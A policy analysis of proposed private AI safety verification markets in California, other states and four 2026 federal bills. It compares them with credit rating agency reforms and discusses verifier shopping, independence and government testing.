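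Conventional accreditation usually leaves writing a test, running it and judging the result to separate bodies. In a regulatory market, one private body can do all three, and the government takes the accreditor's place. This saves time because nobody has to wait for a standards committee. But private regulators can differ in what they test as well as how they test it, so a developer that chooses its regulator also chooses its test. Notified bodies that use the same standard, such as EN 1078 for bicycle helmets, can differ only in how they apply it.

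*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a market for private AI regulators. In the model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators look, and regulators have little reason to invest in better tests. The incentives work better when the government rewards regulators by default and withholds the reward from any that missed unsafe behaviour they should have noticed, but this requires the government to find out what they missed.

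### California and other states

California's SB 813 was originally close to Clark and Hadfield's idea. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, nonprofit panels would have written voluntary safety standards and certified AI products against them. The state's attorney general would have designated the panels. Developers of certified models would have gained civil immunity for harms the models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That immunity would have made certification very valuable to developers and given them a strong incentive to seek lenient certifiers.

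Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much milder version of California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" (verifiers). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the verifier's conclusions. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, or conduct that casts doubt on their competence.

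The law omits the immunity and doesn't require any company to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit but needn't treat it as conclusive. Developers therefore gain less from finding a lenient verifier, but they also have less reason to seek an audit. The six grounds for suspending a verifier don't include having approved systems that turned out to be unsafe, which is the ground a regulatory market depends on. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

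Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted verifiers of this kind in several states. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents them as voluntary: government sets safety goals, verifiers develop the technical criteria, and a company that passes can advertise a "gold standard" seal. So far the states have done little more than prepare:

- Virginia's governor signed a law in April that Fathom (2026) called the first by a state to advance the model. It only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* asked a legislative commission to report by 1 November on whether to create a framework for verifiers and, if so, whether the state could license them.
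- Connecticut's legislature passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot, as Fathom reported.
- A Minnesota bill to license verifiers had reached a House committee by 7 April, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026).

### Four federal texts

Four main texts were circulating in Congress by early December 2026, and none had become law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

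Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the new version still relies on private verifiers, but that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills does not cover.

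| | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the developer | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Private evaluators |
| Who approves the assessors | An Under Secretary of Commerce | – | No private licence involved | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Verifiers must show independence from the AI industry and report their funding | – | – | No standards for evaluators |
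| Who pays | The developer, which picks its verifier | – | – | The developer |
| Grounds for losing the licence | Misleading or neglected plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, breach of duties, or unsafe models among those it verified | – | No licence to lose | No licence to lose |
| Legal effect of a pass | None by itself; Commerce can still suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Release also needs the regulator's approval | Models must meet government standards; Commerce can block release | Neither Commerce nor a court has to accept it |

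The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a full regulatory market. It requires developers to hire a verifier if, over three years, they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. No laboratory can directly measure whether a model meets this standard, so each verifier must propose its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary must find every element of the verifier's plan adequate before granting a licence.

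A verifier reports at least every six months to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer can't hide a bad result. The developer has two weeks to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A report doesn't by itself determine whether the developer may release the model.

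Developers below that size but above a lower threshold need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. The July text doesn't require the auditor to be licensed, but it forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result.

Verifiers would also get far more legal protection than TÜV Rheinland had in France. A victim of an AI catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The licence would therefore be the main way to discipline a verifier that was merely careless.

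The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the verifiers' independence would matter even more, because their findings could affect whether a product goes on sale. Anthropic's draft has the weakest controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators and would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's limits on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

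The July FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new verification duties on frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The three December bills would not override stronger state laws. A developer could then face several sets of rules, but a state could still require a better audit if the federal licence were weak.

### Lessons from credit ratings

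Credit rating agencies have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. An agency rates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, using criteria it wrote itself. Several agencies compete, and the borrower usually picks and pays the one that rates its bond. The SEC, the American financial markets regulator, registers the agencies. Before 2008, many American rules also pushed banks, insurers and funds towards highly rated bonds, so a high rating had legal value even to an investor who doubted it. The immunity originally proposed in SB 813 would have given AI certificates a similar value.

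Banks in the 2000s bundled thousands of home loans into securities that investors could hardly analyse. A bank could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary rating and hire the one that offered the highest. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, examined Fitch's growth from a distant third behind Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In industries where Fitch gained more market share, the two larger agencies gave companies higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less accurately. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled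 for hidden differences between industries. Their result weakens the case that competition harmed ratings of ordinary company bonds.

Competition can raise standards. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market*, studied what happened when S&P began rating insurance companies, a market A.M. Best had dominated. S&P set a higher standard for an equivalent grade, and the stronger insurers in each of A.M. Best's grades paid for an S&P rating as well to stand out. A safe AI developer might likewise choose a stricter verifier if its customers could tell that verifier's pass from the others.

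The evidence on who pays is more consistent. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P gave lower grades than Moody's to the same bonds during those years, and that the gap disappeared once S&P charged issuers too. The study wasn't randomised, but its result agrees with that of the Gujarat trial.

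### What changed after 2008

Congress reformed the credit rating industry in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC now inspects every registered rating agency each year and publishes a summary. Rating agencies have to disclose their track records and keep sales staff out of rating decisions. Congress also told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which made a lenient rating less valuable.

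Two bolder reforms failed. The Act exposed agencies to more liability when issuers quoted ratings in the prospectus for a new bond. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, the market for some new securities stalled, and within days the SEC suspended the requirement to disclose ratings. The Senate had also voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each complex security, much as Gujarat assigns auditors. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the SEC never adopted the scheme, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

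Results since then have been disappointing. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave company bonds lower grades but also raised more false alarms, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seemed to be protecting themselves rather than becoming more accurate. In complex securities, they were still tempted to win business with lenient ratings. S&P lost most of its work on one type of commercial mortgage security after a procedural mistake in 2011. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, showed that it then eased its standards relative to its competitors and won back some of the business. The SEC charged S&P with misconduct over these ratings, and in 2015 S&P accepted a one-year ban from rating such deals.

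The FRONTIER Act avoids one weakness of the credit rating system. American law forbids the SEC from regulating how rating agencies arrive at their ratings, whereas under the Act the Under Secretary would have to approve each verifier's methods and could revoke its licence if those methods became obsolete. But developers would still choose their own verifiers.

### Shopping among honest verifiers

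A choice of verifiers can distort results even if none of them is lenient. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) made this argument about credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. If honest agencies make random errors and the issuer publishes only the best grade, published grades will be too high on average. Agencies disagree more about complex securities, which makes the bias larger.

Suppose a model needs a score of 80% to pass a safety test, and its true score is 78%. If honest verifiers measure the score with a standard error of three percentage points, each has about a 25% chance of passing the model by mistake. If the developer can try four verifiers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Shopping for a favorable result is probably easier with AI tests than with bond ratings, given how far apart the national institutes' scores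 and graders were.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule limits such shopping, because the government sees the report of every verifier a developer hires. But a developer could still compare verifiers' methods before hiring one, and the July text doesn't stop it from replacing a verifier that criticizes it. A licensing authority could bar developers from applying to more than one verifier at once, as the EU does for helmet makers, and require them to explain any change of verifier.

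Verifiers may also be too close to the industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that much of their expertise would have to come from former AI company staff, who may still own shares in those companies. It suggests requiring them to sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. All three measures would make verifiers more independent, but a strict cap could exclude the few people who know how to test these models.

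### Judging verifiers by their results

Supporters reply that verifiers, unlike credit raters, would lose their licence if their work failed. When Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, it reported that its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July text, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved don't control catastrophic risk well enough. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act, so it has a good reason to record problems in writing.

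Catastrophes are so rare that a government that waited for them would seldom learn which verifiers were careful. For example, a careful verifier's clients might each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless verifier's clients a 2% chance each. If each verifier has three clients for five years, the careful verifier has a 93% chance of a clean record (0.995¹⁵) and the careless verifier has a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵). The prospect of being proved wrong didn't keep credit raters honest before 2008, even though they face thousands of defaults that anyone can count.

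Outcome audits would need more frequent evidence, and the July text gives the government two sources of it. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including some that harm nobody, within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. The bill doesn't require these assessments, but if the Under Secretary ordered them at random and had another verifier do the work, lenient verifiers would run a real risk of being caught.

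The July text also requires Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, treats this as a lesson from finance. The report can alert Congress to a problem, but it can't change which verifier a developer hires.

### Letting the government do the testing

The simplest way to stop developers from shopping for verifiers is to take away the choice. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, has also proposed a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government evaluators don't depend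 on a developer for fees or repeat invitations, and the law could give them access that METR has to negotiate.

A middle position is for government to write the standards and leave the testing to others. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own safety rules. This approach would restore the usual separation between the body that writes a standard and the body that applies it, provided government can write a standard that verifiers can measure.

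The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article defending the FRONTIER Act, argues that Congress can't simply pay the government's AI centre to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet. Competing private verifiers might develop them faster than one public body would, and several methods are less likely to share a blind spot. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases says outside evaluators would quickly give the government more capacity.

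This is a good reason to involve private researchers, but a weaker reason to let developers choose among them. If nobody has a reliable test, the Under Secretary can't easily tell whether an applicant's methods are adequate. The government would therefore still need its own experts under a licensing system, though it would need fewer to repeat a sample of tests than to run all of them.

Government testing has its own risks. Political leaders could pressure evaluators to pass a favoured company or obstruct one they disliked. Hashim attributes the weakness of Anthropic's draft partly to the company's experience of being targeted by a "capricious" executive branch. Government salaries may also make it hard to recruit from such a small field. Private verifiers could offset some of these risks by giving a second opinion that officials don't control, especially if the law required publication of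 both results.

Developers will have to choose auditors before Congress decides on these proposals. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. The July FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days to write the licensing rules, then give the largest developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. By then, the auditors that developers pick this month could have well over a year's experience inside the companies, which would give them an advantage when they applied for licences.
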